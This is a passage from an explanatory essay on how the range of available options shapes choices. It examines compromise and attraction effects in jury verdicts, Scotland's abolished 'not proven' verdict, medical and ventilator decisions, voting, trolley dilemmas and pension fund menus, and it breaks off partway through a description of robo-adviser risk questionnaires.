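Vidmar's results are good evidence that the available verdicts affect what jurors decide, but they don't show a compromise effect. Suppose 84 of every 100 jurors thought the defendant was guilty of something less than first-degree murder. With only two verdicts available, these jurors had to choose one they thought was wrong. If 46 of them chose not guilty and 38 chose first-degree murder, the totals would be 54 for not guilty and 46 for first-degree murder, which is what Vidmar found. Every juror could have been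 choosing the available verdict closest to their view of the evidence, whichever list they were given.

### Matching the verdict to the evidence

A juror may choose manslaughter because the evidence supports it or because it is the middle option. An experimenter can separate these explanations by keeping the evidence the same and adding a murder verdict, so that manslaughter moves from the harshest option to the middle one. Jurors who match the verdict to the evidence might then switch from manslaughter to murder, but they have no reason to switch from not guilty to manslaughter. Manslaughter's share relative to not guilty should therefore stay the same or fall, as the betweenness inequality requires, and a rise would point to a compromise effect.

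Kaplan and Simon's own experiment allows this comparison. They asked 307 white undergraduates at Wayne State University to judge a driver who had killed a pedestrian. In the strong-evidence version, the driver was drunk, had a bad record and ran a red light. In the weak-evidence version, he was sober, had a good record, and the pedestrian had darted out against the light. A moderate version fell between the two, and a mixed version combined details from both. Each student also saw one of four lists of verdicts. The lists gave the prison sentences for each crime (one to five years for manslaughter, five to 20 for second-degree murder, and 25 to life for first-degree murder) but not its legal definition. The table shows the percentage who chose not guilty.

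| Evidence of guilt | First-degree murder as the only guilty verdict | Second-degree murder as the only guilty verdict | Manslaughter as the only guilty verdict | All three guilty verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 43% | 21% | 0% | 7% |
| Mixed | 80% | 73% | 42% | 36% |
| Moderate | 88% | 59% | 63% | 47% |
| Weak | 100% | 89% | 100% | 87% |
| All versions | 76% | 61% | 49% | 44% |

These figures combine students who read about a Black victim with those who read about a white one, since the victim's race made little difference. They also include one correction, because the printed figure for a group of eight students doesn't fit the paper's totals.

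The available verdicts made a large difference unless the evidence was weak. When the evidence was strong, 43% of students acquitted a drunk driver who had run a red light if the only alternative was first-degree murder, but none did if the alternative was manslaughter. When the evidence was weak, nearly everyone acquitted, whichever verdicts were available.

The compromise effect, however, did not appear. When manslaughter was the only guilty verdict, 43 of 84 students chose it, or 51%. When the list also had two kinds of murder, 33 students chose manslaughter and 31 chose not guilty, so manslaughter got 52% of the choices between those two verdicts. Only seven of the 71 students with the longer list chose either kind of murder. Even if all seven would have chosen manslaughter from the shorter list, its share would have been 56%, so their choices can't have hidden a large compromise effect.

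One part of the data fits a shift toward the middle. With moderate evidence, manslaughter's share rose from 37% to 53% when the list of verdicts was longer, although nobody in that group chose murder. But each figure comes from only 19 students, so the difference could easily be chance. Kaplan and Simon found a significant rise among those who read about a white victim, but that comparison involved 18 people and was one of many.

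The effect is also hard to detect in a road accident case, because first-degree murder may have seemed too far-fetched to be a real option. In Simonson and Tversky's camera test, 21% of people chose the added extreme, while 10% here chose either kind of murder.

### Evidence for compromise and attraction in legal choices

Kelman, Rottenstreich and Tversky (1996), in *Context-Dependence in Legal Decision Making*, found a compromise effect in legal choices. Across five experiments, people judged an option more favourably when it was between two others than when it was at one end of the range. They also judged an option more favourably when a similar but clearly inferior one was available, which is called the attraction effect.

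Brest (2006), in *Amos Tversky's contributions to legal scholarship*, describes how Kelman and colleagues gave mock jurors either two grades of homicide, as some jurisdictions do, or three, as others do. He calls the effects of this difference strong. Adding a third grade can turn what was the harshest verdict into the middle one, but the facts of the case stay the same, so a juror who only matches the verdict to the evidence should not shift toward leniency or severity when choosing between the original two.

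Another reasonable explanation for such a shift is that jurors take the list itself as information about the case. A judge may offer a lesser offence only if the evidence could support it, so jurors who know this could infer from seeing manslaughter on the list that the judge thinks a jury could properly convict the defendant of it. Legislatures, however, decide how many grades of homicide there are before a crime takes place, so that number is not evidence about any defendant. A researcher could therefore rule out this explanation by telling mock jurors that the list comes from state law and would be the same in every homicide trial.

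Another experiment by Kelman and colleagues shows the attraction effect. As Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer (2013) describe it in *Salience Theory of Judicial Decisions*, Stanford undergraduates advised an economist who said her university had denied her tenure because she was a woman. She wanted compensation, a public admission of wrongdoing and progress for women in economics. The university's first offer was an affirmative action plan with no admission or damages, and its second was a public admission and $45,000 in damages. Of the students who saw only these two offers, 50% recommended the second. Of those who also saw a third offer, a public admission and a $35,000 donation to her favourite charity, 76% recommended the second.

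The third offer is clearly worse than the second, because the client could take the $45,000, give $35,000 to charity herself and keep $10,000. It doesn't put the second offer in the middle of a range, so the 26-point rise is not a compromise effect. The result also violates regularity, because the second offer's raw share rose.

Bordalo and colleagues explain the rise by *salience*, the tendency to give extra weight to whatever makes an option stand out. Next to the smaller donation, the second offer's damages look generous. In their model, this works only if the damages are sufficiently larger than the donation. For a client who values a dollar to charity as much as a dollar in her pocket, the donation must be below $36,000. A $40,000 donation would still be clearly worse than $45,000 in cash, but in the model it would not help the second offer, so an experiment with a larger donation could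 test the explanation.

### Juries that have to agree

Kaplan and Simon's students decided alone, but real jurors deliberate, and most American states require them to be unanimous. Koch and Devine (1999), in *Effects of Reasonable Doubt Definition and Inclusion of a Lesser Charge*, put 237 students into 49 mock juries of four to seven people. The juries read an edited transcript of a real murder trial and deliberated until they reached a unanimous verdict. Koch and Devine varied whether the juries could convict on a lesser charge, and whether the instructions defined "reasonable doubt", the doubt that should stop a juror from convicting.

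Juries offered a lesser charge convicted more often overall, but only when the instructions left reasonable doubt undefined. Juries also convicted of murder more often when the instructions defined the standard as "firmly convinced" of the defendant's guilt. The lesser charge may have raised convictions because jurors without a definition judge how sure they need to be partly from the verdicts on offer, and a milder charge seems to require less certainty. This is speculative, and the experiment was small, with 49 juries split among at least four combinations of instructions, or about 12 or fewer for each.

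Koch and Devine also asked jurors before deliberation which verdict they preferred. The instructions affected these individual preferences differently from the juries' verdicts, so experiments on people deciding alone may be a poor guide to what juries do.

Deliberation can also produce a middle verdict when no juror is drawn to the middle. If eight jurors favour murder and four favour acquittal, manslaughter may be the only verdict that all 12 can accept. Craig supports offering juries lesser offences partly for this reason. He cites two studies in which between 5% and 12% of felony juries failed to agree, and he argues that letting jurors settle on a lesser offence is better than pressing the minority to give in. A jury could reach this everyday kind of compromise without any of the psychological effects that Kelman and colleagues studied.

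### Scotland's "not proven" verdict

Until 2026, Scottish criminal courts had three verdicts: guilty, not guilty and not proven. "Not proven" was a middle option in terms of how sure the jury was of guilt, but it was an acquittal with the same legal effect as not guilty. A juror who wanted a moderate punishment could not get one by choosing it.

Smithson, Deady and Gracik (2007), in *Guilty, not guilty, or …?*, ran three studies and found that "not proven" more often replaced outright acquittals than convictions, contrary to the common view that it drew jurors away from convicting. The similarity effect would predict this and may explain it, since the two acquittals had the same result for the accused.

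Smithson and colleagues also asked jurors how likely it was that the accused was guilty. Those who chose "not proven" gave probabilities in the middle of the scale, while those who acquitted outright gave lower ones and those who convicted on a lesser charge of manslaughter gave much higher ones. This supports the matching explanation, in which jurors use the middle verdict to express a middling degree of belief. It isn't conclusive, because jurors might also adjust their stated probability to fit the verdict they have just chosen.

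Jurors who chose "not proven" reported more difficulty and conflict than those who chose any other verdict. Similarly, Simonson's students more often found the decision hard when they chose the middle option. But Smithson and colleagues found no direct evidence that jurors used a third verdict to avoid deciding between conviction and acquittal.

Scotland has abolished the "not proven" verdict in new trials from 1 January 2026. The Scottish Parliament passed the *Victims, Witnesses, and Justice Reform (Scotland) Act 2025* in September 2025 by 71 votes to 46, with one abstention, according to STV News' *Scotland's not proven verdict abolished in all new trials* (2026). Trials already under way could still end in "not proven". The Law Society of Scotland's *Concerns remain as new era begins with not proven abolition* (2025) explains that this applies if the court had read the indictment to the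 jury before 1 January or, in less serious cases without a jury, if the first witness had been sworn in by then. The Law Society remains concerned about the effect of removing the verdict.

The number of convictions won't clearly show the effect of abolishing "not proven", because the majority needed to convict rose on the same day. The Scottish Government's *Abolition of not proven verdict* (2025) explains that the requirement went from a simple majority of the 15 jurors to at least two-thirds, or from eight jurors to ten. If "not proven" mostly replaced "not guilty" verdicts, abolishing it should barely change the number of convictions, while the higher threshold should reduce it. The Government is bringing in measures to allow more detailed research into jury deliberations, which could show how jurors who would once have chosen "not proven" now vote.

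### Who draws up the list

Several parties determine which verdicts jurors can choose from. The legislature defines the grades of an offence, the prosecutor chooses the charge, either side can usually ask for a lesser offence, and the judge decides whether the evidence allows it. None of them can add a verdict more lenient than not guilty, so acquittal is always at one end of the range and the defence can't make it the middle option. A prosecutor, however, can make a lesser charge look moderate by adding a harsher one.

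Two court rules limit range framing, and neither has an equivalent when an adviser writes three savings plans. The judge can't include a lesser offence without evidence for it, and each side can ask for one that the other has left out. These safeguards work only if someone uses them. In August's trial the judge kept the middle verdicts off the list although both sides objected. In Miami in 1980, a jury acquitted four former police officers over the beating death of a Black insurance executive, and 16 people died in the days of rioting that followed. According to Craig, many lawyers blamed the prosecution for not seeking a compromise on a lesser offence.

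Judges also control the order in which jurors consider the verdicts. Craig describes two common instructions. Under the "acquittal" instruction, jurors must unanimously acquit the defendant of the main charge before they can discuss a lesser one. Under the "reasonable doubt" instruction, they can move on as soon as they have reasonable doubt about the main charge. The acquittal instruction makes jurors consider the verdicts one at a time, from the harshest down, which might weaken any pull toward the middle that comes from comparing the whole range at once. Craig objects to this instruction because it puts pressure on minority jurors.

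A court awarding damages doesn't choose from a list of verdicts, but the parties can still influence the range of amounts that seem reasonable. Bordalo and colleagues describe an experiment by Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich in which federal magistrate judges set damages for a man who lost the use of his legs after a truck with faulty brakes hit him. Some judges first had to rule on a motion to dismiss the case because it was worth less than the $75,000 minimum for a federal court. All but two rejected the motion, yet the judges who ruled on it awarded an average of $882,000, while those who did not awarded $1.25 million.

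## Do patients, doctors and voters also favour the middle?

A third option often changes medical decisions, but researchers have seldom found that it moves anyone toward the middle. More often, the extra treatment leads doctors to start nothing new, or makes a similar but better treatment look good. Evidence from politics supports the compromise effect more strongly, but there is less of it. In one moral dilemma, people approved of an option much less once it became the middle one.

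### One drug or two

For *Medical decision making in situations that offer multiple alternatives*, Redelmeier and Shafir (1995) mailed medical scenarios to three groups of professionals. Some people in each group chose between two options, and the others had a third. In one scenario, 287 family physicians in Ontario decided whether to start a new medication for a patient with osteoarthritis and chronic hip pain. When one drug was available, 72% prescribed it, but when two similar drugs were available, 53% prescribed either.

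The share who prescribed nothing new rose from 28% to 47%, although the only change was an extra drug. This violates regularity, and the difference is statistically significant (p < 0.005). But it isn't a compromise effect, because two similar drugs and no drug don't form a range with a middle. If the options are ranked by how much treatment the patient gets, the doctors moved toward the lowest one. Redelmeier and Shafir think some doctors found it hard to choose between the two drugs and so started neither.

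Redelmeier and Shafir found similar shifts in the other two groups. In one, 352 neurologists and neurosurgeons decided which patient should have priority for surgery on the carotid artery in the neck. In the other, 41 members of Ontario's parliament were more likely to keep every hospital open when they had two candidates for closure instead of one. Only 32% of the legislators replied, so their result is weak evidence. According to the Stanford University News Service's *Common psychological pitfall can skew complex medical decisions*, Redelmeier and Shafir called such psychological factors "often mild" in medicine.

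Two later teams gave doctors versions of the hip scenario. The table shows the percentage who prescribed a new drug.

| Study | Doctors | One drug available | Two drugs available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redelmeier and Shafir | 287 in Ontario | 72% | 53% |
| Roswarski and Murray (2006) | 192 in Indiana | 55% | 56% |
| Altinger and colleagues (2025) | 402 across the US | 58% | 68% |

In *Supervision of Students May Protect Academic Physicians from Cognitive Bias*, Roswarski and Murray found no overall effect, but then separated doctors who supervised medical students from those who didn't. Among those who didn't, the share who put off treatment rose from 33% with one drug to 63% with two (p = 0.04). Among supervisors it fell from 49% to 37%, which was not a significant change. They concluded that teaching protects doctors from the bias. But they also looked at experience, workload, fatigue and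 continuing education, and checking that many characteristics can easily produce one result at this level by chance.

In *Multiple Suggested Care Alternatives and Decision-Making of Primary Care Physicians*, Altinger and colleagues found the opposite of the 1995 result. In their second scenario, a patient with back pain asked for more oxycodone, an opioid, and an on-screen alert suggested non-opioid painkillers instead. When the alert listed one alternative, 31% of doctors switched to it. With two, three and four alternatives, 55%, 59% and 55% switched. Doctors choosing at random would also have switched more often with two alternatives than with one, but the share should have kept rising with three and four.

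Altinger and colleagues suggest that the number of alternatives may have acted as an implicit recommendation. This would be contextual inference, since a doctor who sees several non-opioid drugs listed may conclude that the opioid is the unusual choice.

However, people still sometimes turn away from options that resemble each other. In *The Context of Available Options Affects Health Care Decisions*, Dumas, Gonzalez and colleagues gave scenarios to 155 psychiatrists, 149 gynaecologists and 89 nurse managers. All three groups chose a given option more often when it had two alternatives than when it had one, even when the two alternatives were only partly alike. A second alternative can therefore help or hurt the option it competes with, and the experiments don't yet explain which to expect.

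### Who gets the ventilator?

Other medical experiments added a clearly inferior option and found the attraction effect. Schwartz and Chapman (1999), in *Are More Options Always Better?*, found it among 40 doctors training in internal medicine, who chose medications for three patient cases. *Testing the decoy effect to increase interest in colorectal cancer screening* reports two online experiments with people who did not intend to have the screening test. Adding an inferior screening option made them more willing to have the target test, and the size of the effect depended on how clearly the target was better.

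Heydari, Meyer and Chabris (2025), in *Medical rationing choices of laypeople and clinicians are often illogical and inconsistent*, tested both effects with the same patients. The participants were 2,007 Americans recruited online and 1,256 doctors, nurses and other clinicians from one US health system. All the clinicians and about half the laypeople imagined that several Covid-19 patients needed the only available ventilator and would die without it. The other laypeople decided who should get the only dose of the antiviral drug remdesivir, in a scenario where death without it was not certain. The last column of the table shows the average number of years the ventilator would add, which is a patient's chance of survival multiplied by the years of life expected after surviving.

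| Patient | Chance of survival with the ventilator | Life expectancy after surviving | Average years gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25% | 11 years | 2.75 |
| B | 21% | 15 years | 3.15 |
| D | 16% | 13 years | 2.08 |
| E | 16% | 22 years | 3.52 |

Some people chose between patients A and B, and others could also choose D or E. Patient D is worse than B on both attributes but has a longer life expectancy than A, so adding D should raise B's share through the attraction effect. In the ventilator scenario, B's share did rise, from 38% to 48% among laypeople and from 37% to 45% among clinicians, though only 1% of the clinicians chose D. In the remdesivir scenario, B's share hardly changed (41% without D and 42% with D).

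Adding patient E put B in the middle but did not increase B's share. Across the two scenarios, B's share relative to A was 39% in the pair and 37% when E was also there (p = 0.42). E was a serious option, chosen by 25% in the remdesivir scenario. The comparison included more than 1,300 people, so the standard error is about 3 points. A true gain of 10 points, the low end of what the consumer experiments suggest, is therefore very unlikely. Heydari and colleagues tested only laypeople for this effect, so clinicians might behave differently.

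The researchers knew of no earlier studies of the compromise effect in medical decisions. Choosing between patients is very different from choosing a treatment, so it is still unclear whether offering a third option for a dose or screening schedule would draw patients to the middle one.

### Insurance and life support

Choosing health insurance is closer to ordinary shopping. In *Giving more detailed information about health insurance encourages consumers to choose compromise*, Chick, Hawkins and Soberman (2023) asked 241 students in Toronto and Paris to imagine starting a job in Chicago and choosing their cover. In each of four categories, such as dental care, they could take a basic, an enhanced or a superior plan. The superior plan had the highest premium and the lowest bills, but all three plans had the same average total cost, $120 a month. Half the students saw short labels for what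 the plans covered. The other half saw some of the labels spelled out, with "diagnostic tests" replaced by blood tests, X-rays, scans and so on.

| Plan | Short labels | Detailed labels |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 43% | 36% |
| Enhanced | 29% | 39% |
| Superior | 28% | 25% |

Every student saw the same three plans, so the shift that Chick and colleagues call a compromise effect did not come from a plan becoming the middle one. The experiment shows that people can favour the middle of a fixed range more when they feel less sure of what they need. Students who read the detailed labels did not expect more medical claims on average, but their estimates varied much more (a variance of 56 against 33). The extra information seems to have made them less certain, which complicates the idea that people favour the middle more when they know less.

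A trial with patients offers only weak evidence of a compromise effect. *Intuitive vs Deliberative Approaches to Making Decisions About Life Support* compared patients who answered quickly and under mental load with patients who thought carefully. On the only question with three answers, the careful group seemed slightly more likely to prefer low-intensity treatment overall. The paper suggests that the patients under load may have defaulted to the middle answer. But the statistical analysis slightly favoured no difference between the groups, the trial did not vary the range of options, and the suggestion conflicts with the evidence that time pressure weakens the compromise effect.

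### Choosing the middle and looking centrist

In politics, adding an extreme option can lead more people to choose the position that is now in the middle, which is a compromise effect. It can also make that position look more moderate, even if nobody changes their vote. The political scientist Gabor Simonovits (2017) studied the second effect.

Suppose two candidates stand at 40 and 60 on a scale from 0 (far left) to 100 (far right). If voters are spread evenly along the scale and each votes for the nearest candidate, the two split the vote 50/50. If a third candidate enters at 80, voters may now describe the one at 60 as a centrist, but that candidate loses every voter above 70 to the newcomer and gains none from the candidate at 40. The vote becomes 50/20/30, and the middle candidate's share of the votes cast for the original two falls from 50% to 29%.

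Looking moderate wins votes only from people who value moderation itself, or who are unsure where they stand and use the range to work it out. Suppose these voters raise the relative share of the candidate at 60 to 65%, while the newcomer still takes 30% of the vote. The candidate then gets 65% of the remaining 70%, or about 46%, which is fewer votes than before but enough to win instead of tying.

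A party may gain more from a radical pressure group than from a radical rival on the ballot, because the pressure group takes no votes from it. An extreme position that people only hear about in public debate may still affect how they vote, much as the unavailable batteries in Simonson's experiment changed people's choices between the two they could have.

A shift in how people judge something does not always change what they choose. *The Influence of Irrelevant Anchors on the Judgments and Choices of Doctors* (Brewer, Chapman and colleagues, 2007) found that irrelevant numbers strongly influenced doctors' and patients' judgements of risk, but that treatment choices were the same whether the number was high or low. To learn whether an extreme candidate helps a moderate one, researchers therefore have to record votes as well as ask people where the candidates stand.

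*Decoy alternatives in policy choices* (Herne, 1997) applied the attraction and compromise effects to choices between policies. Heydari and colleagues cite earlier research that found both effects in choices of political candidates and of policies. Most early experiments on such effects used hypothetical choices, but Herne (1999) found that the effects persisted in gambles with real money. Hypothetical choices may also be less of a problem in studies of politics than of shopping. Shoppers have to live with what they buy, but a single vote almost never decides an election, so real voters also have little personal stake in choosing carefully.

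### The trolley problem with three options

Moral dilemmas test whether other options still influence people's choices when a firm rule applies, such as not killing an innocent person. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone acts. Most people approve of flipping a switch to send it down a side track where it kills one person, but disapprove of pushing someone off a footbridge to stop it. Shallow, Iliev and Medin (2011) combined the two versions in *Trolley problems in context*.

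In the study, 168 students rated each available action from −3 (disapprove) to +3 (approve). Pushing always killed one person and doing nothing always let five die, but flipping the switch killed two people in some versions and four in others. This made the switch the middle option, since it killed more people than pushing but was less disturbing. Each row of the table is a separate group of students.

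| Available actions | Push (1 dies) | Switch | Do nothing (5 die) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push or do nothing (n = 43) | −0.70 | | 0.19 |
| Switch killing 2, or do nothing (n = 42) | | 1.07 | −0.40 |
| Switch killing 4, or do nothing (n = 19) | | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| All three, switch killing 2 (n = 43) | −1.33 | −0.95 | 0.23 |
| All three, switch killing 4 (n = 21) | −0.24 | −0.57 | −0.86 |

Adding the option to push someone made students less likely to approve of the switch, the opposite of what the compromise effect predicts. Approval fell from 79% to 23% when the switch killed two people, and from 68% to 38% when it killed four. Shallow and colleagues interpret this as a similarity effect. Approval of pushing fell when students could also choose a switch that killed two people, which is similar to pushing. When the switch killed four, which is similar to doing nothing, approval of doing nothing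 fell instead.

The two versions look less alike if the switch is compared with doing nothing, which is closer to what relative share measures. The switch that killed two people went from 1.47 points ahead of doing nothing to 1.18 behind, a strong reversal. The switch that killed four went from 0.05 ahead to 0.29 ahead, a negligible change in such small groups.

The similarity effect is usually explained by a new product taking buyers from the one it resembles. That explanation doesn't fit ratings very well, because these students could approve of every option or none instead of having to choose one. The third option must have changed how students saw the others. Even the disapproval of pushing, which some researchers have called universal, was much stronger in one set of three than in the other.

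Shallow and colleagues also describe an experiment in which Huebner and Hauser added a second side track, again with one person on it. Like the Ontario doctors with two similar drugs to choose from, people with two similar ways to intervene were more likely to do nothing.

### What shopping leaves out

Nobody can say which trade-off between a camera's price and quality is correct, but medical choices often have a defensible answer, and it may lie at an end of the range. Someone who wants to save the patient most likely to survive should always choose patient A. Someone who goes by life expectancy, or by the average years gained, should choose B over A, but E once E is available. None of these rules picks B, the middle patient, from all three, and people who follow either of the last two switch from B to E, which lowers B's share relative to A.

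Rules can't be the whole explanation, because people followed them loosely. About four in ten laypeople named one of these three rules as the best policy for a hospital, but 43% of them had just chosen a patient the rule would have rejected. Clinicians were no more consistent, at 44%. Heydari and colleagues think people work out their preferences from the patients they are choosing between, which is also how the compromise effect is supposed to arise. The ventilator result is therefore surprising under that theory, and it also suggests that medicine is different.

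Strong commitments should also weaken the pull toward the middle. In Evangelidis's product tests, favourites gained almost nothing from being in the middle, and a loyal party voter has a favourite before the campaign begins. But other context effects can still affect committed people. In the cancer screening experiments, people who said they would "definitely not" have the test were less likely to choose it, yet the decoy still worked after the researchers adjusted for how strongly people objected at the start.

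The third difference is that doctors, legislators and voters make choices that bind other people. Simonson's argument predicts a stronger compromise effect in these cases, because the middle is the safest choice for someone whose tastes are unknown. That reasoning applies to a dose or a tax rate, where the middle gives each side part of what it wants, but not to a ventilator, because patients A and E both die if patient B gets it. Flipping the switch is no compromise for the people on the side track either. Both experiments included an option that was nominally in the middle but wasn't a compromise for the people affected, which may be why neither found the effect.

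A patient choosing between three doses for herself is much more like a shopper. She may care about both relief and side effects, know little about either, and have no rule for weighing one against the other, all of which should make her more likely to choose the middle dose. Her doctor has usually determined which dose that is by deciding which three to mention.

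## What do retirement fund menus and robo-adviser risk levels show?

A worker choosing a pension fund also picks from a list someone else wrote. Pension choices are useful for studying the compromise effect because researchers can measure the risk of each option and rank the options by it. A portfolio with 60% in shares is riskier than one with 40%, whoever offers it, so we can check whether an offered range is fair.

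### How a workplace pension menu works

In a *defined contribution* plan, such as a 401(k) in the United States, part of each worker's pay goes into an investment account, and the pension depends on how the investments do. The *sponsor*, usually the employer, is the composer of the menu, and workers divide their money among the funds the sponsor picks. They can mix funds to reach any level of risk between the safest and the riskiest fund, but they can't go beyond either. If the safest fund holds 40% in shares, nobody in the plan can hold less.

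US rules give sponsors a reason to offer a wide range. A sponsor gains some protection from liability for workers' choices if, among other conditions, the menu has at least three diversified funds with materially different risks, which together let a worker reach any level of risk normally appropriate for them. This limits how much sponsors can influence choices through the ends of the menu, but not through the middle. A menu of funds with 0%, 20% and 100% in shares spans the same range as one with 0%, 80% and 100%, but their middle funds differ by 60 percentage points.

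Many workers never choose from the menu at all, and its order can't influence those who never look at it. In a traditional plan, workers have to sign up, while under automatic enrolment the employer signs them up unless they object. NBER's *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools* describes automatic enrolment as a way of harnessing inertia. Mitchell and Utkus (2003) report in *Lessons from Behavioral Finance for Retirement Plan Design* that participation among new employees at one large US firm rose from 37% to 86% after it introduced automatic enrolment. Most of these employees kept the savings rate and the conservative investment that the employer had set.

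For those who do choose, one decision can last for years. Mitchell and Utkus looked at 2.3 million savers with the investment company Vanguard and found that fewer than 10% a year changed how they divided their new contributions. A saver who picks the wrong fund because of the range on the menu may therefore keep it until retirement.

### The same portfolio at the end and in the middle

The economists Shlomo Benartzi and Richard Thaler ran the most direct test in a study published in 2002. They asked members of a retirement plan at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) to choose from short menus like those a privatized Social Security system might offer. The portfolios ranged from A, the safest, to D, the riskiest. All three menus included B and C, and Mitchell and Utkus report how many people preferred C to B.

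| Menu | Position of B | Position of C | Preferred C to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | Middle | Riskiest | 29% |
| B, C | Safer of two | Riskier of two | 39% |
| B, C, D | Safest | Middle | 54% |

The last column compares only B and C, so it can be read like a relative share. Adding D raised C's figure by 15 points, and adding A lowered it by 10. Both changes violate the betweenness inequality. Each portfolio gained when it became the middle one, so this is a compromise effect, not polarization.

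The 25-point gap between the first and last menus is about the same size as the gap Simonson found with the unavailable batteries. Suppose B holds 30% in shares and C holds 60%, and 100 savers each choose one. Moving 25 savers from B to C raises the group's average holding of shares by 7.5 points, although nobody's age, income or tolerance for risk has changed.

Mitchell and Utkus think the savers were following a simple rule, "avoid extremes, pick the middle option". Some may instead have inferred that whoever designed a national pension menu would put the normal choice in the middle. The choice was also hypothetical, so the result doesn't show how far people would move their own savings.

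### Savers who don't prefer their own portfolio

Benartzi and Thaler also asked whether savers liked the portfolios they had already chosen. According to Logue's summary in *How Much Is Investor Autonomy Worth?* (2003), UCLA employees rated three portfolios, without knowing which was which, based on the range of retirement income each might produce. One was their own, one matched the average allocation of everyone in the plan, and one was the median portfolio, with half the plan's portfolios riskier and half less risky. Of these employees, 62% rated the median portfolio highest and 21% preferred their own. Mitchell and Utkus give a higher figure for the median, about eight in ten, but the same 21% for people's own portfolios.

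This looks like a strong compromise effect, and the design favours one. The average and median portfolios come from the same group of savers, so they are probably close together. If the average portfolio held 60% in shares and the median 65%, only people who held between 60% and 65% would see their own portfolio in the middle, and everyone else would see it at one end.

But the study can't separate extremeness aversion from other explanations. Benartzi and Thaler thought many savers had first chosen badly because they lacked investment knowledge or didn't understand their own preferences. A saver who notices that another portfolio is better will prefer it wherever it falls in the range. A sharper test would be to show each saver their own portfolio between a safer and a riskier one and see whether it became more popular.

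In a second survey, Benartzi and Thaler studied employees of the healthcare company SwedishAmerican who had rejected a recommended portfolio and built their own. A consulting firm had based its recommendations on each employee's age and other basic facts, without asking about attitudes to risk. The employees surveyed rated their own portfolio, the plan's average portfolio and the recommended one. According to Logue, 61% preferred the recommended portfolio to their own.

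### Dividing the money evenly

Menus can influence savers even if nobody avoids the ends. Thaler and Benartzi (2001), in *Naive Diversification Strategies in Defined Contribution Saving Plans*, showed that some people follow the *1/n strategy*, which means dividing contributions evenly across the *n* funds on offer. If a menu has *s* share funds and *b* bond funds, someone who follows this rule puts the following fraction of their savings in shares:

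$$\frac{s}{s+b}$$

A saver who splits their money equally among the funds on a menu puts 50% in shares if the menu has one share fund and one bond fund. If the sponsor adds a second share fund that holds much the same companies as the first, the portion in shares rises to 67%. The new fund gives savers almost no new way to invest, so someone who wanted half their money in shares should still have half in shares.

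In one of their experiments, different groups of savers divided their money between two funds. The balanced fund mixed shares and bonds. The middle column below assumes that it held half of each and that everyone split their money evenly.

| Funds offered | Share of savings in shares, if split evenly | Average found |
|---|---|---|
| Shares and bonds | 50% | 54% |
| Shares and balanced | 75% | 73% |
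| Bonds and balanced | 25% | 35% |

Many people split their money 50/50, but savers offered a bond fund and a balanced fund leaned towards the balanced one. The average proportion held in shares still varied by 38 percentage points depending on which two funds people saw. With menus of five funds, people also held more in shares when more of the funds were share funds.

The 1/n strategy and the compromise effect need different tests because people who split their money evenly respond to the number of funds of each kind, while people who avoid extremes respond to how safe the safest fund is and how risky the riskiest is. Adding a second bond fund identical to the first would make the even splitters hold more bonds, but it would barely affect those who avoid extremes, because the safest fund would be as safe as before. In the experiment with portfolios A to D, people had to choose between ready-made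 portfolios, so even splitting can't explain the result.

Splitting money evenly across funds can be reasonable. The theoretically best mix depends heavily on the funds' expected returns, which nobody can estimate well, and an even split avoids the errors in those estimates. It works poorly when the menu is lopsided, because it treats three similar share funds as three different investments.

### Evidence from real plans

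If employers offer more share funds because their workers like shares, plans with more share funds would hold more shares even if the menu influenced no one. *Individual Account Investment Options and Portfolio Choice* (Brown, Liang and Weisbenner, 2007) followed US 401(k) plans over time to control for differences in workers' preferences between firms and between years. The proportion of options in an asset class, such as company stock or bonds, still had a significant effect on how much of the plan's money went into that class. Most funds newly added to these plans were actively managed share funds with high fees. As menus grew, the proportion of money in cheap index funds fell, so savers paid higher fees and earned lower returns.

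This is good evidence that menus influence real savings, but it doesn't show how. Two different rules, neither involving a pull toward the middle, can produce the same result. If a menu has six share funds and three bond funds, a plan will hold about 67% in shares whether every worker splits their money evenly across the funds or every worker picks one fund at random.

In a 2014 article in *Judgment and Decision Making*, Andrea Lippi looked for that pull toward the middle in Italian workplace pensions. His data covered 27 pension funds with 1.7 million members, from 2007 to 2011. Each fund offered between two and five "investment lines", printed in order of risk. The law put members who made no choice into the guaranteed line, so Lippi counted only those who had chosen. His index of how concentrated the choices were squares each line's percentage, so the shares in this table are the square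 roots of his figures.

| Menu | No risk | Very low risk | Low risk | Balanced | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lines (6 funds) | 28% | | | 72% | |
| Three lines (13 funds) | 12% | | | 75% | 13% |
| Four lines (6 funds) | 13% | | 35% | 49% | 3% |
| Five lines (2 funds) | 6% | 11% | 52% | 26% | 4% |

Lippi emphasises that 75.8% chose the balanced line when it was the middle of three, compared with 71.4% when it was one of two. The gap is much larger when the balanced line is compared only with the no-risk line. Its relative share was then 72% in the menus of two and 87% in the menus of three. That 15-point difference happens to match the rise in the UCLA experiment when D was added to B and C.

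The low-risk line was the middle option only in the menus of five. Its share relative to the balanced line was 42% in the menus of four and 66% in the menus of five. The ends of the range were the same in both, and the extra line was a very-low-risk one, which should have drawn members away from the similar low-risk line. Lippi's text gives the low-risk line a higher share in the menus of five, 67% instead of 52%. The two figures may count different members, because he left out some whom a company merger had moved to new lines.

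These comparisons are weaker than the number of members suggests. Lippi reports that the differences are significant at *p* < 10⁻¹⁰ in each of the five years, but that calculation treats members as independent, when members of one fund work in the same industry and hear the same advice. The comparison of two lines with three is between six funds and 13, and the one for the low-risk line includes only two funds with the longer menu. If workers in those two funds were unusually cautious, the low-risk line would have been popular wherever it was on the menu. The five years are not separate tests either, because people rarely change their investments.

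"Balanced" is an appealing name for a pension investment, and it may also have attracted people who would not have chosen the same line under a plainer label. The balanced line was already the favourite in the menus of two, and Evangelidis's experiments with hard drives and cameras found that favourites gained little or nothing from being in the middle. Either pensions differ from hard drives and cameras in this respect, or some of the 15 points came from differences between the funds. The UCLA experiment and the Italian data do point in the same direction, and they have different weaknesses, since the experiment was hypothetical and the Italian data weren't randomised.

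### From a questionnaire to a risk level

A *robo-adviser* is an online service that uses an algorithm to recommend a portfolio and, usually, to manage it. The process varies by firm but normally has four steps.

1. The client answers questions about age, income, savings, goals, when she will need the money, and how she would react to a loss.
2. The firm gives each answer points and adds them up. Some firms keep separate scores for how much risk she can afford and how much she is willing to take, and go by the lower one.
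3. The firm converts the score into a numbered risk level, each of which has its own portfolio.
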